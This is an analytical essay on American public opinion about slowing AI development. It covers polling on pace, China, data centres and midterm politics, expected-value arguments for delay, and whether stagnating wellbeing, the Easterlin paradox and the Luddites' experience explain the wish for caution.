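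Young people are less worried about AI than older people in the two opt-in polls, but more worried in the probability samples. The AI Policy Institute found 41% of voters aged 18 to 34 more concerned than excited, against 73% of those aged 65 and over, and adults under 45 were likelier than older ones to tell YouGov that the pace was about right. But people under 30 worried more about speed than those over 60 in AP-NORC's poll, and 65% of them told ABC that AI is bad for society, compared with 53% of people aged 40 and over. Opt-in panels probably attract the young people who like technology most, so the probability samples deserve more trust here. A campaign that relied on an opt-in poll might overlook its young supporters.

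### When the question names a price

Opponents of strict regulation usually say that it would hand the lead in AI to China. Several pollsters have built that argument into the question:

- Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reported a Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters preferred a careful approach and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China.
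- Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, found a majority of 2,702 registered voters for stricter rules even if they might cost the US its lead. Republicans were less keen, but more of them chose rules than rejected them.
- Gallup, working with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group concerned with American competitiveness, found 80% for keeping safety rules even if AI then develops more slowly.
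- America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, asked the same question before and after people considered China becoming the world leader in AI. The share wanting AI developed as quickly as possible rose by 14 points, to 33%.

The last poll is the most informative because it shows how much the argument changes the same people's answers. It shifted about one in seven, and the fastest course still had only minority support, though the sponsor had good reason to hope for more. However, the poll was taken before mid-2024, and a warning in a survey is much weaker than months of news about Chinese models overtaking American ones would be.

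Few Americans think the US has a lead in AI to lose. In June 2026, 36% told Pew Research Center that China was ahead, 12% said the US was, 18% said the two were level, and a third were unsure. Thinking China is ahead may make people either less or more worried about the US falling behind. eMarketer's *Americans doubt US AI leadership as China gains an edge in perception* reports that 43% call American leadership very or extremely important.

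An agreement with China would let the US be cautious about AI without losing ground to its rival, but Americans doubt that one would work. America's New Majority Project found that 74% did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to keep to limits on AI. In a Fox News (2026) poll in May, voters split 51% to 49% over whether the US should coordinate its AI rules with other countries, with six in ten Democrats in favour and six in ten Republicans against.

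These questions mention only the drawbacks of delay for the country or for science. Nobody has asked people whether they would accept slower treatment for their own illness or a more expensive subscription, and support for delay would probably fall further if someone did.

### Data centres and the midterms

People have little influence over the pace of research at OpenAI, but they can oppose data centres at local planning meetings. In YouGov's late-May poll, 60% opposed building data centres in their community and 24% supported it. In October, ABC News found that about two-thirds of people opposed new data centres anywhere in the country, and more opposed them nearby. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) cites data from Heatmap Pro showing that a record number of projects were cancelled in the first quarter of 2026, amid local resistance. Morgan Stanley analysts said public pushback was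 becoming "a binding constraint". In July, New York adopted a one-year pause on data centre construction.

The cancellations are weaker evidence of public power than they look. Companies have proposed far more data centres than before, so more would be cancelled even if nobody objected, and some projects fail for lack of money or a grid connection. But a moratorium is a deliberate political act, and it goes further than anything governments in the US have done about AI models themselves.

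It is hard to tell whether opponents of data centres object to AI itself or to the effects on their bills and land. Opponents who gave Quinnipiac their reasons mostly mentioned electricity and water. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's panel, opposition grew while people's view of AI's effect on the country hardly changed. Both findings suggest that the objection is to the effects on bills and land.

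A wording experiment points the other way. When the AI Policy Institute offered voters a choice between banning data centres locally and allowing them with no AI-specific rules, 57% chose the ban. Support for the ban fell to 38% when the alternative was a data centre under AI rules. These covered safety, security, transparency, extreme risks and help for workers such as retraining, but would not have lowered electricity bills or saved water. So about a third of the ban's supporters gave it up in return for rules about AI alone, unless they took the rules as a sign that the site would be run responsibly. The 38% who still chose the ban may object to the bills, the noise or the view.

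YouGov found that 60% would oppose a new data centre nearby, while 48% thought new data centres bad for the country and 22% thought them good. Most opponents therefore seem to object to the building boom wherever it happens. Rising electricity prices could explain this just as well as dislike of AI, since people share a grid with distant data centres.

Data centres became prominent in major races before the November 2026 midterm elections, according to Ortutay and Sanders, but AI as a whole seems to have mattered less to voters. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes a September poll of 1,502 registered voters for Alex Bores's new organisation. Bores had lost a race for Congress in New York after the AI industry made him a top target. Half of the voters said that AI was moving too fast, yet they ranked it last among 13 issues. The result is more believable because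 the group would have liked a higher ranking.

Voters who cared about AI had no obvious party to choose. AP-NORC found that 23% trusted Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. Only 31% approved of Trump's handling of AI. People who want the government to control AI but trust neither party to do it have a reason to prefer a blunt rule, such as a moratorium, because enforcing it takes less skill and honesty from officials.

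### Why someone who expects benefits might want delay

A person may think AI will probably be very good for humanity and still support a pause, because building a dangerous system can be irreversible, while a pause can usually be lifted. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value."

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new kind of system has a 90% chance of bringing benefits worth 100 units and a 10% chance of doing lasting damage worth 300. Building it now has an expected value of 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 300, or 60. Waiting a year reduces the possible benefit to 95 units, but gives researchers a 50% chance of recognising the dangerous kind in time and not building it. Waiting therefore has an expected value of 0.9 × 95 − 0.5 × 0.1 × 300, or 70.5, so it is the better choice even for someone who thinks a good outcome is 90% likely.

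The result depends on people learning something during the delay. Waiting loses 0.9 × 5, or 4.5 units, and avoids up to 30 units of expected damage, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of recognising the danger is above 15%. A pause without safety research would not reach that threshold. The argument also assumes that the damage would be lasting. If people could easily undo it, they would do better to build the system, watch it and correct mistakes.

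Delay also gives a government time to share the gains. In the earlier invented case, AI raises 90 incomes in every 100 by 10% and cuts the other ten by 60%. For someone who doesn't know which group they will be in, that is as bad as a certain loss of about 0.6%. If each winner paid 5% of their original income to the losers, the winners would still gain 5% and the losers would lose 15% instead of 60%. The expected change in welfare would then be 0.9 × ln 1.05 + 0.1 × ln 0.85, or about 0.028, equivalent to a certain gain of 2.8%. If passing such a scheme took two or three years, a person could reasonably want to delay the technology until it passed.

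But a pause does not create the scheme. Governments tend to act on job losses after they happen, and a few quiet years might remove the pressure to act. Slower change would also do little by itself for new graduates, whom AI seems to be hurting first. If firms shrink an occupation gradually by not replacing people who retire, existing staff keep their jobs but graduates still find no openings.

### What delay would cost

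The most direct objection is that sick people would wait longer for the benefits of AI. In the Swedish screening trial, for example, radiologists who used it found more breast cancers. A pause on systems more powerful than today's would leave that software in use, though, so this benefit is a stronger argument against slowing the use of AI in general than against pausing work on more powerful systems. That kind of pause would delay cures that nobody has found yet. If Demis Hassabis is right that AI may help to end all disease by about 2035, each year of delay would mean an enormous number of preventable deaths. Somebody who takes that forecast seriously should set the loss from waiting far above the 5 units in the example. They should probably raise the damage too, since a system that could do so much for medicine could also help someone make a weapon.

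Foreign rivals weaken the case for a pause. In the same example, waiting avoids an expected 15 units of damage, but only if nobody else builds the dangerous system meanwhile. If the loss from waiting is 4.5 units, delay is still worthwhile as long as the chance that a rival presses ahead is below 70%. If losing the lead would mean a further loss of 10 units, the limit falls to 42%. The argument about China therefore depends on how likely China is to press ahead, and a credible agreement would largely answer it. Over 1,100 AI workers from companies including OpenAI, Google and Meta have asked the US to support international tools for deliberately pacing development, according to eMarketer. Without an agreement, someone who is nearly sure that China will press ahead should oppose an American pause even if they fear the technology.

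Rules can also protect large companies from smaller competitors. A compulsory safety review costing a hypothetical $20 million would be a minor expense for the largest developers but could bankrupt a start-up. That gives people some reason for suspicion when the heads of AI companies ask for a slowdown. The suspicion is most justified when they ask for licences and reviews. A pause on developing anything more powerful than today's best systems would stop the leaders from advancing while smaller firms caught up, so it would be odd for a market leader to want one for commercial reasons alone.

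In the AI Policy Institute's poll, voters preferred mandatory standards to a ban by three to one, but standards may be more open to industry influence because large companies have the most room to shape their details. Voters also preferred government-led standards to company-led ones, by 62% to 24%. Government leadership would limit that influence only if the officials writing the standards had enough expertise not to depend on the companies for it.

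## Whether stagnating wellbeing explains the wish to slow AI

About two-thirds of Americans think AI is advancing too fast. Part of the reason may be that people who feel decades of new technology have not improved their lives see little to lose by slowing AI. This can explain the wish to slow AI only if people do feel that life has stopped improving, and if those who feel it most are warier of AI because of it.

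Low expectations of AI give someone a reason to slow it only when there is also some danger, since the speed of AI would not matter to a person it neither helped nor harmed. In the earlier invented example, building a new system had a 90% chance of a benefit worth 100 units and a 10% chance of damage worth 300, for an expected value of 60. Someone who judges by the last thirty years and expects a benefit of only 20 units gets 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 300, or −12. The benefit would have to be about 33 units for the expected value to be zero. Two people can therefore agree on how dangerous AI is and still disagree about building it.

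### People's own lives and the life of the country

In a 1999 Pew Research Center survey, 63% of Americans said their lives were better than those of family members in the 1950s, but only 44% said life in the US as a whole had improved. Pew reported that people with incomes below $20,000 were the only large group in which most did not think their own lives were better.

Few people credited technology directly. Of the 63% of adults who said their lives were better, 40% mentioned the economy or jobs, 14% modern conveniences and 13% technology. At most about 17% of all adults (0.63 × 27%) gave either of the last two reasons. Yet nearly all Americans approved of the radio and the car that year, so people can like technology without crediting it for their better lives. Of those who thought life in the country had got worse, only 1% mentioned too much technology, while 69% mentioned moral breakdown,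 mostly crime.

Later surveys used a different question, which appears in Pew Research Center's *Life Better or Worse Than in the Past Report Topline* (2017): whether life in the country is better or worse than fifty years ago "for people like you". Business Standard's *69% Indians believe life today is better than 50 yrs ago* gives the American result for 2017, and Pew's *Americans take a dim view of the nation's future* (2023) gives the later ones. The figures are percentages.

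| Year | What people compared | Better | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Their own life with their family's in the 1950s | 63 | 12 |
| 1999 | Life in the US with the 1950s | 44 | 30 |
| 2017 | Life for people like them with fifty years earlier | 37 | 41 |
| 2021 | Life for people like them with fifty years earlier | About 38 | 43 |
| 2023 | Life for people like them with fifty years earlier | 23 | 58 |

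The earlier 63% and the later 23% who said life is better are not directly comparable, because the later question is partly about the country and falls somewhere between the two questions from 1999. The starting point also moved from the 1950s to 1973, so the later comparison leaves out two decades of fast growth. Among answers to the same question, the big change came between 2021 and 2023, when "worse" rose by 15 points. That looks more like a reaction to inflation and the aftermath of the pandemic than a gradual judgment on fifty years of technology.

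Older adults and White adults feel the decline most, rather than the poorest or youngest groups. In 2023, 65% of people aged 50 and over said life was worse for people like them, compared with 51% of younger adults. The figure was 63% among White adults, 53% among Hispanic adults, 48% among Asian adults and 41% among Black adults.

Longer-running surveys show the same difference between how people rate their own lives and how they rate the nation. *Public opinion trends in American society* (Druckman, Brocheux and colleagues, 2026) uses two academic surveys with probability samples, begun in 1948 and 1972. People's reports of their own finances, health and happiness stayed fairly stable over the decades, with some sharp falls since 2020. Their satisfaction with democracy, sense of having a say in politics and confidence in institutions fell for decades.

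One of the stable measures doesn't show whether people became richer. Respondents placed their family's income on a five-point scale from far below average to far above average, and the mean was 2.92 in both 1972 and 2024. Because the scale measures relative income, the mean would be the same whether everyone had become twice as rich or nobody had gained anything. The separate question about satisfaction with one's finances avoids this problem.

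European data show a similar pattern. *Were COVID and the Great Recession well-being reducing?* examines surveys from 2002 to 2020 that used ratings from 0 to 10. Satisfaction with the economy, the government and democracy fell more sharply in 2008 and 2020 than happiness or satisfaction with life. After the 2008 fall, satisfaction with the economy, the government and democracy did not return to its 2006 level until 2016.

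Americans have now become less hopeful about their own futures too. Gallup asks them how good they expect their lives to be in about five years. Associated Press' *How Americans’ optimism about their future has changed, according to new polling* (2026) reports that about 59% gave a high rating in 2025, the lowest share in almost twenty years. The Washington Times (2026) puts the 2020 share at 68.3%. Gallup's research director, Dan Witters, attributed the latest drop mainly to declines among Hispanic adults and Democrats after Donald Trump returned to office.

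### Earnings and the feeling of decline

Earnings data give a less gloomy picture than the polls. Getting Better Foundation's *What the Data Says About America's Next Chapter*, a newsletter summarising Pew's figures, reports that Americans are somewhat better off than in 1976. The typical worker earns more than then, but graduates received most of the increase. The share of adults with a bachelor's degree has more than tripled since 1970.

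These facts help explain how averages can rise while people feel that nothing has improved. Suppose that graduates always earn $60,000 and everyone else always earns $40,000, and that the share of graduates rises from 11% to 33%. Average earnings rise about 10%, from $42,200 to $46,600, although no job pays more than before. Asked about "people like you", someone without a degree would correctly report no progress, while a family whose children went to college would correctly report some.

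The job market for young people has recently become a large part of public pessimism. In Pew Research Center's *Majorities of Americans say key financial milestones are harder* (2026), 64% of 10,091 adults said it was harder for young people to find a job than it had been for their parents' generation, up from 39% in 2021. Some respondents probably had AI in mind. If so, AI is adding to the sense of decline, which therefore cannot be the only cause of worry about AI.

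Americans' pessimism about the country also varies from poll to poll. Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans say the country's best years are behind us* found that 59% held that view in December 2025. Six months later, Marist Poll's *America 250, July 2026* (2026) found that a majority thought the nation's best days were still to come, though people lacked confidence that future generations would be better off. In Pew Research Center's *On the Country's 250th Anniversary* (2026), 43% expected the economy to be stronger in 2050, up from 32% in 2023, while worry about AI stayed level over those three years.

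### The Easterlin paradox

Economists have argued for fifty years about whether growth makes people happier. Richard Easterlin noticed in the 1970s that richer Americans reported being happier than poorer ones, but that Americans as a whole had not become happier as the country grew richer. *Of Tax, Crime, and Happiness* describes this Easterlin paradox as happiness not continuing to rise with income in the long run, past a certain level. Possible explanations are that people compare themselves with others, so a rise in income that everyone receives leaves nobody feeling ahead, and that people get used to what they have.

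Critics dispute the finding using data from many countries. The economists Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers argued in 2008 that life satisfaction rises with income, between countries and over time, and that the effect doesn't stop at any income level. They argued that each doubling of income adds about the same amount of satisfaction. They too treated the United States as an exception, because its happiness had not risen with its income.

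The two sides disagree less about rich countries than they appear to. If income grows by 1.6% a year, roughly the rate of American productivity growth since 2007, it takes about 44 years to double. At 6% a year, it takes 12. If each doubling adds half a point to life satisfaction on a ten-point scale, the slow country gains about a tenth of a point per decade, which few surveys could tell apart from noise, and the fast one gains about four-tenths. Stagnant satisfaction in America is therefore compatible with either theory.

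In the AI debate, the Easterlin paradox matters most to people who expect AI to bring growth. Someone who accepts the paradox could believe every forecast of abundance and still doubt that abundance would make them happier. If the happiness from higher income fades but the harm from losing a career does not, caution is sensible even when the average person becomes richer. Redistribution might ease the loss, but *Of Tax, Crime, and Happiness* reports that researchers also disagree about whether taxes and welfare payments can raise a society's happiness.

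### The national mood and worry about AI

In January 2026, 29% of Americans were satisfied with the way things were going in the country and 69% were dissatisfied. AP-NORC found that a similar share, 64%, think AI is developing too fast, but this similarity is very little evidence that the two views are linked. If both figures held for the same population, anywhere from 33% to 64% of people could be both dissatisfied and think AI is developing too fast, and 44% would be if the two views were unrelated.

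Trends over time give better evidence. Satisfaction with the country fell from 33% in March 2021 to 21% in January 2022, according to Pew Research Center, but worry about AI barely changed between the 2021 and 2022 surveys. Worry then jumped 14 points in 2023, while satisfaction changed little, from 24% in November 2022 to 22% the following July. Most of the drop in satisfaction therefore came at least a year before most of the rise in worry. Satisfaction had been as low as 12% in the summer of 2020, when the public was not yet alarmed about AI.

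The change of president in 2025 allows a rough estimate of how strongly the national mood affects worry about AI. Satisfaction depends heavily on which party holds the White House, and that year it moved in opposite directions among Republicans and Democrats. The table gives percentages. The 2023 worry figures for each party are estimates based on the national total and a gap of about 15 points between the parties.

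| | Satisfied, July 2023 | Satisfied, May 2025 | More concerned about AI, 2023 | More concerned about AI, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 10 | 58 | About 60 | 50 |
| Democrats | 35 | 8 | About 45 | 51 |

Among Republicans, satisfaction rose by 48 points and worry fell by about ten. Among Democrats, satisfaction fell by 27 points and worry rose by about six. In both groups, worry changed by about two points in the opposite direction for every ten-point change in satisfaction.

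At that rate, the fall in national satisfaction cannot explain the jump in worry in 2023. Satisfaction fell by two points, which would have raised worry by less than half a point, but worry rose by 14 points. A rise that large would have required satisfaction to fall by about 70 points, more than the share of people who were satisfied to begin with.

The estimate could be too high or too low. Some of the change in worry may come from the change in who oversees AI rather than from mood, in which case the true effect of mood is smaller. But people often say they are satisfied because their party has won, without feeling any better about their own lives. If that is happening here, the question is a poor measure of wellbeing, and real changes in people's lives could matter more than the estimate suggests.

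Republicans and Democrats also differ much less on the speed of AI development than on satisfaction with the country. In January 2026, 54% of Republicans were satisfied, compared with 8% of Democrats, a gap of 46 points. In late May the parties were only five points apart on whether AI was developing too fast. That gap reached 22 points only in September, after Trump had opposed a slowdown. Party leaders probably did more to divide the parties on this question than feelings about the country did.

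Age differences fit the wellbeing account better. In 2023, people over 50 were more likely to say that life had got worse and more likely to worry about AI. By 2026, the youngest adults were the most pessimistic about 2050, and adults under 30 had come to worry more about AI than people aged 50 to 64. However, young adults may think the country will get worse partly because they expect AI to take entry-level jobs.

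The evidence on income fits this explanation less well. According to *Pew survey finds most Americans believe nation's best years are in the past* (2026), a local report of Pew's findings, people on lower and middle incomes were more likely to think the country's best years were over, while those on upper incomes were evenly split. But Palm and colleagues' survey found no clear link between income and support for developing AI.

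Differences by political ideology give the account some support. The same report says that nearly two-thirds of liberal Democrats were pessimistic about the country fifty years from now, and fear of AI ending humanity has also risen most among liberals. But both findings could result from liberals having a president they dislike.

### Countries where life has improved

In 2017, people in countries whose economies had grown fast were the most likely to say that life had improved. Pew Research Center's *Worldwide, People Divided on Whether Life Today Is Better* (2017) reports that 88% in Vietnam thought life for people like them was better than fifty years earlier, compared with 10% in Venezuela. Business Standard gives figures of 69% for India, 68% for South Korea and 65% for Japan. Across 38 countries, the correlation between this answer and a good opinion of the national economy was 0.68,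 so the two measures share a little under half of their variation.

People in several of these countries, including India, Japan and South Korea, are hopeful about what AI will do for jobs. People in China and India only weakly prefer safety to innovation, and Lundgren and Tallberg suggest this may be because people in countries at an earlier stage of development want growth through technology.

Germany is a counterexample to this explanation. In 2017, 65% of Germans said that life was better than fifty years before, about the same share as in India and far more than the 37% in the United States. But in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, Germans preferred safety to innovation even more strongly than Americans did, while Indians had no clear preference. So believing that life has improved over the long term does not reliably make people want AI to go faster. Recent growth may matter more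 than growth since the 1960s, although Japan has grown slowly for decades and its people are still fairly calm about AI.

The World Values Survey provides mixed evidence on whether material and social advantage goes with approval of AI. Flanders and Nungsari combined measures of education, income, occupation and location into a score for advantage. In a group of rich countries that includes Canada, Japan, Sweden and the United States, people with higher scores tended to think better of AI, after allowing for their other values. But the four countries with the best opinion of AI had comparatively low scores.

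An advantage score does not measure how satisfied people are. The survey asks about satisfaction with life and with household finances, but neither is among the strongest predictors that Flanders and Nungsari discuss. That suggests any direct link with wellbeing is modest, though a model that uses hundreds of related answers can spread the effect of wellbeing across several of them.

### Why discontent could push either way

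Unhappy people do not all have the same reasons for thinking about AI, and some have reasons to want it sooner. At least four mechanisms could connect wellbeing to support for a slowdown:

- **Little expected gain.** People who got nothing from earlier technology expect nothing from this one, so even a small danger outweighs the benefit. Good evidence of personal benefit should change their minds.
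- **Zero-sum thinking.** People who believe that one group's gain is another's loss expect AI's profits to come at their expense. Better products would not reassure them, but a guaranteed share of the profits might. YouGov's finding that 64% doubt AI will create gains for everyone is consistent with this view, although someone can expect unequal gains without expecting to lose.
- **Fear of losing what one has.** This applies most to people whose lives are going well. A homeowner with a secure profession has more to lose from upheaval than someone with neither.
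- **Desire for change.** Someone with an incurable illness, or stuck in a bad job, may welcome a gamble that a contented person would refuse.

The first two mechanisms make discontented people more cautious and the other two make contented people more cautious, so the effects could cancel out in an average. Suppose that 70% of very dissatisfied people want a slowdown because they expect no benefit, 70% of very satisfied people want one because they have much to lose, and 50% of those in between do. A standard analysis that looks for a straight-line relationship would show no effect of satisfaction, even though support for a slowdown is 20 percentage points higher at both extremes than in the middle.

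Lundgren and Tallberg found that support for regulating AI rises with income, education and age, which fits the idea that people fear losing what they have. But the most advantaged people had a weaker preference for safety over innovation. Better-off people may want AI regulated without wanting the rules to slow it down.

Lundgren and Tallberg have also collected most of the data needed for a direct test. Their questionnaire asked people to rate their satisfaction with their country's economy and their household's finances from 1 to 7, but their paper does not report how the answers relate to views of AI. They could compare the preference for safety between people who answered 1 to 3 and people who answered 5 to 7, as they did for perceived risk, and include people who answered 4 to check whether the relationship is nonlinear.

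The sample is large enough to detect a gap of two or three percentage points between sizeable groups, since the estimated difference between advantaged and other respondents had a standard error of 1.1 points. If dissatisfaction with the national economy predicted the preference for safety but dissatisfaction with household finances did not, people would be reacting more to the state of the country than to their own lives. If neither predicted it after allowing for country and income, stagnating wellbeing could not explain much of that preference.

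That analysis would still leave out pauses, which the survey did not cover, and could not show which attitude came first. Pew's standing panel could help, because the same people answer surveys months apart. With a sample of about 3,500 and the same proportions of satisfied and dissatisfied people as in January 2026, the margin of error on the difference between the two groups' worry about AI would be roughly four points. Pew could then follow people whose satisfaction fell and see whether they became more worried about AI than others in the same party.

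Better still, researchers could run an experiment that gives a random half of respondents accurate information on how earnings for people with their education have changed since the 1970s, then asks everyone whether they support pausing AI. If learning about stagnation raised support, that would be the first causal evidence for the wellbeing account. If it changed people's view of the economy but not of AI, that would be strong evidence against the account.

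### The Luddites and Engels' pause

The Industrial Revolution is the best-known case of technology making a country richer long before it made most workers better off. *AI has an awful image problem*, a Financial Times column carried by the Irish Times, calls the Luddites "rational economic actors" because decades passed before ordinary workers benefited from higher productivity.

The economic historian Robert Allen named this delay "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English factory workers in the 1840s. By Allen's estimates, output per worker in Britain rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. Wages therefore fell about 23% relative to output per worker in the first period (1.12 ÷ 1.46 ≈ 0.77) and had recovered most of that by 1900. Historians still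 dispute the wage figures, and Gregory Clark's estimates show workers gaining more during the first period.

A worker aged 20 when the Luddites began to break machines in 1811 was 49 by 1840. On Allen's figures, almost all of that person's working life fell within the pause. The 12% is an average across all workers, and many skilled craftsmen like the Luddites probably did worse. Their resistance was reasonable in terms of self-interest, even though their grandchildren gained a great deal.

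Slowing mechanisation would not necessarily have been good for workers in general. Allen explains the pause in wage growth partly by a shortage of capital. New methods needed factories and equipment, owners paid for these out of rising profits, and wages caught up once enough had been built. If he is right, a slowdown would have protected existing craftsmen but delayed the higher wages that followed, shifting part of the loss to the next generation.

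Today's situation is different because AI seems to be hurting people at the start of their careers more than experienced workers. Someone aged 22 has more than forty years in which to benefit, so the length of the lag matters more than whether there is one. In one scenario, wages grow by 0.5% a year without AI. With AI, they stay flat for a time and then grow by 1.35% a year, as British wages did after 1840. If welfare is measured as the logarithm of income, the later gains make up for a ten-year lag about 26 years after it begins. A 25-year lag would take about 64 years to make up, which is longer than a career. Someone working from 22 to 65 would come out ahead only if the lag were shorter than about 17 years.

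This calculation assumes that the young person keeps a job throughout, and nobody knows how long a lag would last. A government could shorten it by taxing and redistributing the gains before wages catch up. Dario Amodei told the Irish Times columnist that in recent decades growth has been difficult and redistribution relatively easy, and that AI may reverse this. A young adult who expects fast growth but doubts that politicians will share it has a reason to want a slowdown, even if they have benefited from technology so far.
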